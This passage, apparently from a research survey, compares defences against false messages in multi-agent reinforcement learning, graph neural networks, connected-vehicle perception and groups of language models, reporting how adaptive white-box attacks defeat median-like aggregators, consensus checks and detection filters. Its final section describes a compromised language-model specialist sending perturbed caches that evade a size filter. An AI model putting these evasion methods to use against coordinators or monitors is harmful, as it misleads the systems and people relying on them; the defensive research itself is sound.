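| Gold Panner, nine regions | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In Gold Panner, only one of three agents sees the gold, and AME often or always fails even without an attack. Yuan and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, say this is probably because the message subsets leave out the one message that matters.

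The table also shows that testing with random noise can be misleading. Noise reduced the undefended team's success in Gold Panner with four regions by only 2 percentage points, but learned attacks reduced it by 50. In Hallway with three corridors, AME succeeded 79% of the time under noise and never under the learned attacks. The noise and the learned attacks had the same limit on how far they could change a message, so the difference comes from the direction of the change. The learned attackers may not have been trained against AME, in which case an attack trained against it could do more damage in the tasks where AME still succeeded.

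Yuan and colleagues also compare AME with MA3C when only some agents' messages are false, which suits AME better. In StarCraft with a scout and two fighters, they report success rates for AME of 0.81 without an attack, 0.76 under noise and 0.60 under learned attacks, against 0.86, 0.84 and 0.81 for MA3C. But each of the three agents receives only two messages, and AME requires fewer than half of them to be false, so even one false message breaks this requirement.

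### DMAC and AME under random and learned messages

The DMAC paper compares AME with DMAC, which trains a team with some of its links missing. The teams used T2MAC, a communication method in which agents choose whom to message, and faced either random false messages or a learned attack. The table gives some of the success rates in per cent.

| Defence and task | Random messages | Learned attack | Extra loss under the learned attack |
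|---|---|---|---|
| AME, StarCraft | 39.3 | 37.6 | 1.7 |
| AME, Cooperative Navigation | 48.2 | 42.4 | 5.8 |
| DMAC, StarCraft | 69.9 | 60.4 | 9.5 |
| No defence, Traffic Junction | 43.6 | 45.8 | −2.2 |

Random messages alone cut AME's win rate in StarCraft by more than half, from 82.2% without an attack. This is puzzling because fixed attacks from one or two senders had hardly any effect on AME in Sun and colleagues' tests.

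Differences between the tests could explain this. Sun and colleagues measured the reward of a single victim in tasks where one agent's actions do not affect another's reward. In StarCraft, a mistake by one agent can lose the battle for the whole team. If false messages give each of nine agents a 1% chance of a wrong action at each step, at least one agent makes a mistake in 8.6% of steps. T2MAC may make this worse, because false messages can more easily form a majority when a receiver hears from only a few teammates. Varying only the number of false senders could separate these explanations.

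In Traffic Junction, the learned attack did slightly less damage than random messages, though part of the difference may be chance. If each figure came from 500 episodes, two equally strong attacks would often differ by about three points. Still, this result doesn't suggest that training made the attacker more harmful than random messages.

### What the difference between two attacks can reveal

Let $R_{\text{random}}$ and $R_{\text{learned}}$ be a team's true average scores under the two attacks, and $R_{\text{worst}}$ its score under the most harmful attack with the same number of false senders and the same limits. Then

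$$R_{\text{worst}}\le\min\big(R_{\text{random}},R_{\text{learned}}\big).$$

If a defence scores much lower against a trained attacker than against random messages, the random messages were too weak a test, as in Yuan and colleagues' Hallway tasks. A small drop may mean that the defence leaves the attacker nothing to exploit, that the attacker's training failed, or that random messages had already caused most of the possible damage.

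The last two seem more likely for AME in StarCraft, where the extra loss was 1.7 points but the team won only 37.6% of its battles. DMAC lost 9.5 extra points but still won far more often. The drop between two attacks is therefore a poor measure of robustness. The lower of the two scores is more informative, although it may still be well above the worst case.

Xue and colleagues still provide the clearest evidence that refitting an attack matters. They froze their filter and trained the attacker again, and the team's return fell. Because the defence had not changed, the new attacker alone caused the fall.

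Unless attackers are trained against each defence, even the ranking of two defences is uncertain. Suppose one defence scores 60 against an attacker trained on the undefended team and another scores 50. If new attackers trained against each defence reduce the scores to 30 and 45, the second defence is the better choice. The published rankings already depend on who ran the tests. AME, ADMAC, MA3C and DMAC each did best overall in their own developers' comparisons. AME lost almost nothing to two false senders in its own tests but did much worse in the other three comparisons.

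## What happened when robust aggregators in graph neural networks met adaptive attacks?

The closest evidence on adaptive white-box attacks against median-like aggregators comes from graph neural networks, which label the nodes of a graph. In the usual test datasets, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations, and the network predicts each paper's topic. Every node has a vector of features, such as the words in the paper. In each layer, a node pools its neighbours' vectors with its own and passes the result on:

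$$h_v'=\sigma\big(\mathrm{AGG}\{(a_{vu},\,Wh_u):u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}\}\big).$$

Here $h_u$ is the vector of node $u$, $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of node $v$, $a_{vu}$ is the weight of a link, $W$ contains trained weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The node is in much the same position as a receiver, because a trained network acts on a pool of vectors from several sources, some of which may be false. There are also important differences:

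- The attacker usually adds or removes links and doesn't write vectors. A new link brings in the vector of an existing node, so the attacker has to choose from the vectors already in the graph.
- Adding links makes the pool larger, and the false vectors can become a majority. In a team, the number of senders is fixed and the compromised ones are assumed to be a minority.
- The output is a single label, and all wrong labels count equally. There is no sequence of actions in which one mistake costs much more than another.

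### The Soft Medoid and the Soft Median

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, introduced a smooth version of the medoid, the most central of the received vectors. Their Soft Medoid is a weighted average of the vectors $m_1,\dots,m_n$, with weights

$$s_i=\frac{\exp\big(-\frac1T\sum_j\lVert m_j-m_i\rVert\big)}{\sum_q\exp\big(-\frac1T\sum_j\lVert m_j-m_q\rVert\big)}.$$

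A vector close to most of the others gets a large weight, and an isolated one gets almost none. The result is the medoid at a very low temperature $T$ and the mean at a very high one.

Computing all these distances takes a lot of memory when a node has many neighbours. The Soft Median of Geisler and colleagues, which appeared earlier as a smooth stand-in for the median, needs only each vector's distance to the coordinate-wise median. In its original form, each vector has a single weight:

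$$s_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert m_i-\mathrm{med}\rVert}{T\sqrt d}\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a vector.

Both rules have the best possible breakdown point, one half, at any finite temperature. To see why, suppose $h$ honest vectors are at the origin and $b$ false ones are at a single point a distance $p$ away. Under the Soft Medoid, the weight of a false vector relative to an honest one is $e^{-(h-b)p/T}$. If $h>b$, this weight shrinks faster than $p$ grows, so a very distant false vector has almost no effect.

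A false vector near the honest ones can shift the Soft Medoid. With five honest vectors, two false ones and $T=1$, the shift is largest, about 0.04, when the false vectors are 0.38 away, and it is less than 0.001 when they are 3 away. The breakdown point describes the effect of distant vectors, so an attacker who knows the rule will keep the false vectors close to the honest ones.

### The robustness first reported

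Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann measured robustness mainly with randomized smoothing, using random additions and removals of links as the noise. They calculated how many links an attacker could add without changing a node's label. The table shows the average of this number for correctly labelled nodes in Cora ML, a citation network, along with the graph neural network's accuracy without smoothing.

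| Pooling rule | Added links certified, on average | Accuracy without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.25 | 83.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.41 | 80.1 |
| Medoid | 0.73 | 72.4 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 0.66 | 82.3 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=0.5$ | 0.79 | 79.5 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$ | 0.89 | 77.0 |

Lowering the temperature improved robustness but reduced accuracy somewhat. The Soft Medoid did far better than the mean, but even its best average was below one link. The coordinate-wise median improved little on the mean. These figures describe the smoothed network, so they do not directly measure how much harm an attack on the median itself could do. The paper also tested the networks without smoothing, but only against fixed attacks transferred from another network.

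Geisler and colleagues reported that the Soft Median's accuracy on Cora ML was 82.4% without an attack. When the attacker changed 10% of the links, accuracy fell to 75.2% under a transferred attack and 69.0% under an adaptive attack computed on the Soft Median network itself. An undefended network scored about 64% under either attack, so the adaptive attack roughly halved the defence's apparent benefit.

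The choice of optimizer also affected how robust the defence appeared. A greedy attack, which rarely reverses a change, did slightly more damage to the undefended network than a PGD attack that could revise its choices. But against the Soft Median, the greedy attack left accuracy at 74.9%, almost 6 points higher than PGD did. An evaluator who picked the attack that worked best on the undefended network would therefore have overestimated the defence.

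### Fitting an attack to each defence

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 defences and found that hardly any of the papers proposing them had used an adaptive attack. Before running any experiments, they chose seven defences of different kinds, usually the most cited of each. They tuned the defences' settings for robustness so that poor settings would not make a defence look weak. Their attacker knew the network, its parameters, the data and every defensive step.

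| Defence | How it works | How they adapted the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | removes links between nodes with dissimilar features | considered only links that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | simplifies the matrix of links | replaced the simplification with an estimate of how much of each new link survives it |
| RGCN | represents nodes as distributions and gives uncertain features less weight | used gradients directly, with a small change for numerical stability |
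| ProGNN | learns a cleaned graph during training | attacked several trained copies, dropped a slow training term and started from a successful attack |
| GNNGuard | gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes in every layer | let gradients through for links that the filter removes |
| GRAND | trains on randomly altered features | fixed the random choices and started from an attack on ProGNN |
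| Soft Median | gives less weight to vectors far from the median | computed weights for nodes that are not yet neighbours |

The Soft Median attack had to overcome a different gradient problem from the one in a message layer. Suppose node $u$ is not yet a neighbour, so the weight $a_u$ of its link is zero. Let $x_u$ be its vector and $z$ the pooled vector, $z=\sum_j a_js_jx_j/\sum_j a_js_j$. If the median stays fixed, then adding a little of the link changes $z$ by

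$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_u}=\frac{s_u\,(x_u-z)}{\sum_j a_js_j}.$$

The defence computes $s_u$ only for existing neighbours, so every candidate link has a gradient of zero. Mujkanovic and colleagues computed each node's distance to the median whether or not it was a neighbour, which gave every candidate link a usable gradient. They also switched off a preprocessing step that discards weak links. They then ran PGD, starting from a strong attack on an undefended network, and tested the resulting perturbation on the unmodified defence.

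Developing a first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. Across all seven defences, the adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. Robustness here is the area under a curve of accuracy against the number of changed links, so the figure does not mean that accuracy fell by 40 points. For attacks on all test nodes at once, the area includes only accuracy above that of a network that ignores links.

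Under adaptive attacks, almost half of the defences tested did worse than an undefended network. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the links. The Soft Median and GRAND remained more robust than the undefended network in some settings, but by less than their developers had reported.

The attacks also changed to suit the defence. Against the Soft Median, attacks on individual nodes tended to add links to nodes with similar features, probably because the rule would have given dissimilar ones little weight. Deleting links was also unusually effective. The equivalent in multi-agent reinforcement learning would be blocking honest messages, which an attacker who controls only some senders cannot do.

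### How adaptive attacks changed the ranking

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, adding more defences and their own proposal, RUNG. The table shows accuracy (%) on Cora ML when the attacker changes 20% of the links to make the trained model mislabel as many test nodes as possible.

| Defence | No attack | Transferred attack | Adaptive attack |
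|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 62.1 | 60.9 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 83.7 | 68.4 | 60.0 |
| ProGNN | 85.6 | 64.8 | 63.0 |
| GRAND | 86.1 | 70.0 | 61.6 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 74.8 | 63.1 |
| Soft Median | 85.0 | 73.0 | 69.5 |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 81.3 | 71.8 |
| Network that ignores links | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

GNNGuard did slightly better than the Soft Median under the transferred attack but 6.4 points worse under adaptive attacks, where it also fell below the network that ignores links. A designer who relied on transferred attacks would have chosen the weaker defence. The rankings of communication defences in the previous section could be misleading in the same way.

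The Soft Median lost only 3.5 points more to the adaptive attack than to the transferred one. This is the best sign in these results that a median-like rule offers some real protection, though a better attack could still lower the score.

### When the false vectors become a majority

Attacks on single nodes show the limits of the Soft Median more clearly. The next table gives the attacker's budget as a percentage of the target node's links, so a budget of 50% lets the attacker change two links for a node that has four. The figures are the percentages of target nodes in Cora ML that the network still labels correctly under Hou and colleagues' adaptive attacks.

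| Budget | No defence | Soft Median | RUNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.7 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| 20% | 40.7 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 62.7 | 72.7 |
| 100% | 2.7 | 46.7 | 70.7 |
| 150% | 0.0 | 8.0 | 69.3 |
| 200% | 0.0 | 8.7 | 69.3 |

The sharp drop between 100% and 150% roughly matches the breakdown point. A node with four links pools five vectors, including its own. A budget of 100% lets the attacker add four false vectors, so four of the nine are false. With 150% it can add six, a majority of the eleven. The match is only approximate because links have different weights, the network pools more than once, and the attacker can also delete links or alter those of the node's neighbours.

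The rows up to 100% are the relevant ones for a team with a minority of compromised senders. In these rows, robust aggregation is much more accurate than no defence, but it still loses a lot of accuracy. The Soft Median's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 46.7% before the false vectors could outnumber the others. In the 50% row, it was already less accurate than a network that ignores links, which labels 72.6% of the nodes correctly.

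Hou and colleagues explain this loss by relating the Soft Median to two other defences, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, which performed similarly. All three approximately minimize a sum of distances between vectors. A false vector pulls on the result with the same force however far away it is, so one can do only limited harm, but the effects of several on the same side add up.

RUNG replaces the distance $y$ with a penalty that stops growing at a threshold $\gamma$:

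$$\rho(y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y<\gamma,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

A vector's pull is the derivative, $1-y/\gamma$, which falls to zero at the threshold, so vectors beyond it have no influence. RUNG's results are much better than the Soft Median's for large budgets, but its developers also designed the attack on it. The history of these defences is a good reason to wait for someone else to attack RUNG before trusting those results.

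### Vectors that the attacker writes

Adding nodes to a graph resembles sending false messages more than adding links does, because the attacker can choose the new nodes' features. Hou and colleagues tested such an attack with 100 new nodes on Citeseer, another citation network. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 28.1% without a defence, from 74.8% to 38.9% with the Soft Median, and from 75.7% to 51.1% with RUNG. They don't say whether they adapted the attack to each defence. Even so, accuracy with the Soft Median ended far below the roughly 68% that a neural network achieves on this dataset without using the links.

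Writing a vector lets the attacker place it at the centre of the pool. In the two-number example, the honest messages are $(0,2)$, $(1,1.6)$, $(2,1)$, $(6,0.5)$ and $(7,0)$, and the receiver keeps going while $0.1x+2y-1.5$ is positive. At $T=0.5$, a temperature that Geisler and colleagues used on small graphs, the Soft Median of these messages is about $(1.79,1.13)$ and the margin is 0.93.

Now suppose two compromised senders both send $(3,0.5)$. This is the coordinate-wise median of all seven messages, so the two false messages together get 88% of the weight. The aggregate becomes about $(2.89,0.57)$, the margin falls to −0.07 and the receiver stops. The hard medoid of the seven messages is also $(3,0.5)$. An attacker who could only add links would need to find an existing node with a suitable vector.

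Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann found in their tests that making the Soft Medoid more robust to changed links made it less robust to changed features, although they also describe a setting that improves robustness to changed features. Results for link attacks may therefore overstate robustness to false messages.

### The size of the pool

Nodes in Cora ML have about four links on average, so a robust rule has few neighbors to compare. Both Geisler papers therefore report their main results with diffusion, a step that also connects each node to others a few links away and keeps up to 64 of its strongest connections. Geisler and colleagues note that the Soft Median would lose much of its robustness without this step.

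A receiver that gets only four or eight messages cannot enlarge its pool this way. It could ask teammates to forward messages from others, but a compromised teammate could then alter those messages too. The Soft Median's accuracy figures therefore probably overstate how well a median over a handful of messages would perform.

In a team of agents, RUNG's threshold, like a median, could discard an honest warning that only one agent sends, while an attacker can keep its messages within the threshold. This weakness is hard to see in citation networks because papers that cite each other usually share a topic, so a very different neighbour is often misleading even without an attack.

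Teams that communicate in several rounds should also be cautious about applying a robust rule in each round. Hou and colleagues compared a version of RUNG that does all its learned processing before pooling with one that alternates between processing and pooling. Under an adaptive attack that changed 20% of the links on Cora ML, the version that processes first scored 71.8% and the alternating version 64.3%. They suggest that learned processing between layers can hide the difference that revealed a false vector in the first layer. The same could happen when agents process an aggregate and send a new message based on it.

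## What do attacks on features shared between vehicles and between language models show?

Connected vehicles and some groups of language models send one another newly computed vectors while they work, as communicating agents do. A compromised machine can therefore alter the numbers in these vectors directly. In most attacks on graph networks, the attacker instead rearranges links between existing vectors.

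In collaborative perception, vehicles exchange vectors to see past obstacles. Each car turns its laser scan into a feature map, a grid of the surrounding ground with a learned vector in every cell, and sends it to nearby cars. The receiving car shifts and rotates the incoming maps to line up with its own and fuses them cell by cell, for instance by averaging. A detection network then outputs a box for every vehicle it finds in the fused map. The fusion step corresponds to the aggregator, and the detection network corresponds to the receiver policy but outputs boxes instead of an action.

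### Messages optimized through a mean and a median

Tu and colleagues tested a white-box attack on such a system in 2021, using laser scans simulated from recordings of real traffic. Let $m_i$ be the attacker's honest feature map, and let $G$ be the fusion and detection networks together. The attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathrm{error}\big(G(m_1,\dots,m_i+\delta,\dots,m_N)\big).$$

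With $\epsilon=0.1$, random changes had no effect on detection, but optimized changes made it worse. The study measures accuracy by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the network misses cars, detects cars that aren't there or puts them in the wrong place. When the victim shared data only with the attacker, AP fell from 82.2 to 7.6. The attack did less damage as more honest cars joined. The table shows AP for groups of four and six cars, each with one attacker.

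| Fusion rule | Four cars: no attack | Attack | Six cars: no attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 89.3 | 12.9 | 92.4 | 41.8 |
| Graph network with a mean | 89.9 | 52.3 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| Graph network with a median | 87.1 | 67.7 | 90.8 | 86.3 |
| Graph network with a soft median | 89.7 | 61.4 | 92.5 | 85.0 |

Replacing the graph network's mean with a median reduced the loss from the attack from 37.6 points to 19.4 with four cars, and from 16.8 to 4.5 with six. It also lowered performance by two to three points when there was no attack, which Tu and colleagues attribute to the information that a median discards. These results are more direct evidence about a median than those from citation networks, because the attacker optimizes its own vector and a trained network uses the result immediately.

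However, the attack was fairly weak. To keep up with the traffic, the attacker took only one gradient step per frame, starting from the previous frame's perturbation. Against the graph network with a mean, this build-up of steps lowered AP to 52.3 with four cars, whereas starting afresh in every frame left it at 80.2. An attack on a median probably needs even more steps because of the median's zero gradients.

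The attacker could also change each number by at most 0.1, while a compromised car could send anything. A median may do worse against several attackers. In tests on the network that used a mean, two attackers among six cars reduced AP to 54.5 when they optimized their messages together, and to 64.0 when each ignored the other.

Training the network on attacked messages helped more than changing the fusion rule. With four cars, a network trained against one attacker had an AP of 90.0 under attack, almost the same as with no attacker. Its AP dropped to 82.0 against two attackers and 75.3 against three, while a network trained against three attackers still reached 88.5 against three. But training and testing used the same kind of attack, and a different kind could do more damage, as with learned attackers in reinforcement learning.

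An attacker without the victim's network did little harm. With two cars, messages optimized on a separately trained copy, whose features did not match the victim's, reduced AP only from 82.2 to 81.3. When the attacker used intercepted messages to align its copy with the victim's network, AP fell to 72.5, compared with 7.6 under the white-box attack.

### Comparing results with and without a collaborator

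Many later defences choose whose messages to use, without changing the fusion rule. The car detects objects with its own sensors, repeats the detection with its collaborators' maps added, and rejects collaborators whose maps change the result too much. ROBOSAC, an early version, samples random groups of collaborators until adding a group's maps gives a result that agrees with the car's own. CP-Guard splits the collaborators into two groups, accepts any group that agrees, and keeps splitting any that does not.

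In *CP-uniGuard*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025) extend CP-Guard with a threshold that adapts to recent scores. They test it on a task where the car labels every patch of ground as road, building, vehicle and so on, scored by the overlap between predicted and true labels. A 15-step gradient attack reduced the score from 40.5 to 14.3, and the defence restored it to 39.3. That is only 2.2 points above the 37.1 scored by a car that used only its own sensors. Against another attack, the defended car scored 38.0, a gain of 0.9 points over the same baseline.

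CP-Guard+ avoids the repeated detection. It subtracts each incoming feature map from the car's own and passes the difference to a classifier trained on examples of five attacks. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-Guard+*, compare it with ROBOSAC and with MADE, which checks collaborators one at a time. With one attacker, AP averaged over three attacks was 25.2 without a defence, 62.2 with ROBOSAC, 65.3 with MADE and 71.9 with CP-Guard+. It was 79.9 when every car was honest. (These figures count a box as correct at a smaller overlap than Tu and colleagues require.)

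None of those attacks tried to evade the classifier, a limitation that Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, when each number could change by at most 0.1, the classifier detected only 57% of one-step gradient attacks if its training data included them, and 29% if it did not.

A median compares the senders with one another, so a minority of false messages cannot move it far. These defences instead check for consensus with the receiver's own view. They can work even if most collaborators are malicious, but they have trouble with objects that the receiver cannot see, which are the main reason to collaborate. A threshold loose enough to accept honest reports of hidden traffic also lets false reports through. A single false object also has little effect on the overall agreement. If a car detects 20 vehicles and a false message adds one more, 20 of the 21 boxes still match. How well a consensus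 check performs is therefore weak evidence of how a median would do.

### An attack fitted to consensus checks

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, exploit the areas that honest cars cannot see. Their attack, MVIG, works in four steps:

1. The attacker finds out or estimates which patches of ground each car considers free, occupied or unknown.
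2. It builds a graph with one node per car, and weights each link by how much information the two cars' views share.
3. A network reads the last five graphs and predicts where a false object is least likely to be challenged two frames later. Its training penalizes places where the honest cars' maps would contradict the object.
4. Projected gradient descent computes a change to the feature map within a five-metre square at that place.

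The same method can hide a real car. The tests use simulated scenes with three to five cars. The table shows the percentage of attacks each defence stopped. "Untargeted" is the attack by Tu and colleagues. "Ray-casting" is an earlier attack that adds or removes one chosen object without optimizing the place or time.

| Attack | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | GCP | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
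| Ray-casting, add an object | 12.0 | 18.1 | 12.2 | 83.5 |
| MVIG, add an object | 14.8 | 17.2 | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| Ray-casting, remove an object | 14.2 | 21.4 | 15.0 | 90.1 |
| MVIG, remove an object | 12.2 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 78.2 |

The first three defences stop every untargeted attack but fewer than a quarter of the targeted ones. Fitting the attack further made almost no difference against them, because targeting a single object was already enough to evade them. It clearly helped only against CAD, in which cars exchange maps of free, occupied and unknown ground and flag an object that appears where another car sees free space. The attacker can also use these maps to find places where no honest car can contradict it. Honest messages help an attacker against median aggregation in a similar way.

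The size of the gain against CAD is uncertain. Tao and colleagues also report the share of malicious transmissions that CAD flagged. For added objects, this share fell only from 71.2% to 58.7%, while false alarms rose from 0.8% to 9.1%. The paper defines the flagged share in nearly the same way as the percentage of attacks stopped, but does not explain why the two differ so much.

When the attacker maintained a false object over three frames, CAD stopped 63.2% of the MVIG attacks instead of 32.0%. More honest cars also helped the defense, though the third added little. CAD stopped 15.1% of attacks with one honest car, 32.0% with two and 36.2% with three.

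### From a displaced box to a braking car

A loss of AP does not translate directly into a loss of reward, because a missed car far behind the victim may not matter, while a slightly misplaced one ahead can cause a crash. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) traces the effect of perception errors on driving. Its attack, PosePert, shifts the apparent position of a real car by up to half a metre per frame, into or out of the victim's lane.

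The victim's software tracks other cars over several frames and predicts where they will go, so small errors in the same direction add up. Half-metre shifts produced a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which grew to between three and five metres in the predicted path. The running-average receiver described earlier had the same weakness.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack in a driving simulator where the victim reacted to what it perceived. When they made a neighbouring car appear to be in the victim's lane, the victim braked in 9 of 12 runs on a clear road, and its speed fell by 52% on average within a second. When they made a stopped car appear to be outside the lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. These outcomes are closer to an agent's reward than AP is, but 22 short runs allow only a rough estimate, and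 the researchers did not measure the return over a whole journey.

Each of the older defences detected at most about 13% of these half-metre attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Comparisons across the whole feature map failed because the attack changes only a tiny part of it.

PosePert multiplies the false features by two or three so that they outweigh those from honest cars. In single-frame tests on a network that fuses maps by attention, the attack moved the box close enough to its target in 42% of cases without this amplification and 59% with it. A small network that corrects the false features raised the figure to 75%. The study did not test a median, which would limit the benefit of amplification but might not stop the 42% of attacks that succeed without it.

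Amplification also makes the attack easier to detect. The paper's defence, PoseGuard, compares the cars' features only around objects that could affect the victim's driving. It detected 96% of the full attacks but only 9% of those without amplification. An attacker who knows about PoseGuard could therefore leave out the amplification and still succeed fairly often.

PosePert transferred much better than the attack by Tu and colleagues. In a system that converts the features of different networks to a common format, an attack trained on one network succeeded in 87.5% of cases against a car running another. The conversion makes the networks' features compatible, which Tu and colleagues' attacker had to do using intercepted messages.

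### False internal states between language models

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies groups of language models that answer questions together. Each specialist model sees part of the evidence and sends a coordinator a short text and its KV cache, the internal vectors it computed while reading and thinking. The coordinator can use this cache as its own memory. On 7,405 questions from the HotPotQA benchmark, the group gave exactly the right answer 45.0% of the time with these caches and 24.4% with text alone.

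The main attack tests use 65 questions from another benchmark, HiddenBench, with one compromised specialist. Replacing part of its cache with random numbers, or multiplying that part by eight, reduced correct answers from 32.3% to zero. The specialist's text could still look normal, so a verifier that read only the texts offered limited protection, and correct answers stayed below 16%.

The study reports no results for fusing caches with a median or trimmed mean. The closest method it tests is a filter that divides the size of each specialist's vectors by the median size for its peers, and drops at most one specialist, only if its ratio exceeds 1.25. Against the two fixed attacks, the filter found the compromised specialist on all 65 questions and never rejected an honest one. The share of correct answers rose to 33.8% under one attack and 38.5% under the other.

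A white-box attacker defeated the filter by keeping the vectors at a normal size and using the coordinator's gradients to choose their direction. Correct answers fell to 7.7%, and the filter caught none of the attacks. Random vectors of the same size did no harm, so the damage came from the direction, as it did in the attacks on cars. The attacker knew the correct answer and computed a new perturbation for each question, advantages a real attacker might lack. When it reused a perturbation from a neighbouring question, 24.6% of answers were correct.

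Brito and Baquero also trained a filter to recognize false caches. When the attacker optimized against this filter too, the group answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 10.8% when the coordinator dropped specialists at random. A cryptographic check rejected all 295 caches altered in transit and accepted all 774 honest ones, but it cannot stop a compromised specialist, because the specialist can sign its own false cache.

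A coordinate-wise median acts on the content of the vectors, so it might also discard useful evidence. Brito and Baquero point out that an honest specialist can be the outlier because it saw something the others did not. In one test, the group answered 21 questions correctly, and for 10 of them, removing a single specialist made the answer wrong. The size filter avoids this problem because unusual evidence does not make a specialist's vectors unusually large.

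Caches are also harder to combine than feature maps. Cars can align their grids so that each cell covers the same patch of ground, but specialists read different texts, so the same position in two caches usually refers to different words. The median of those entries may be meaningless as input to the coordinator.
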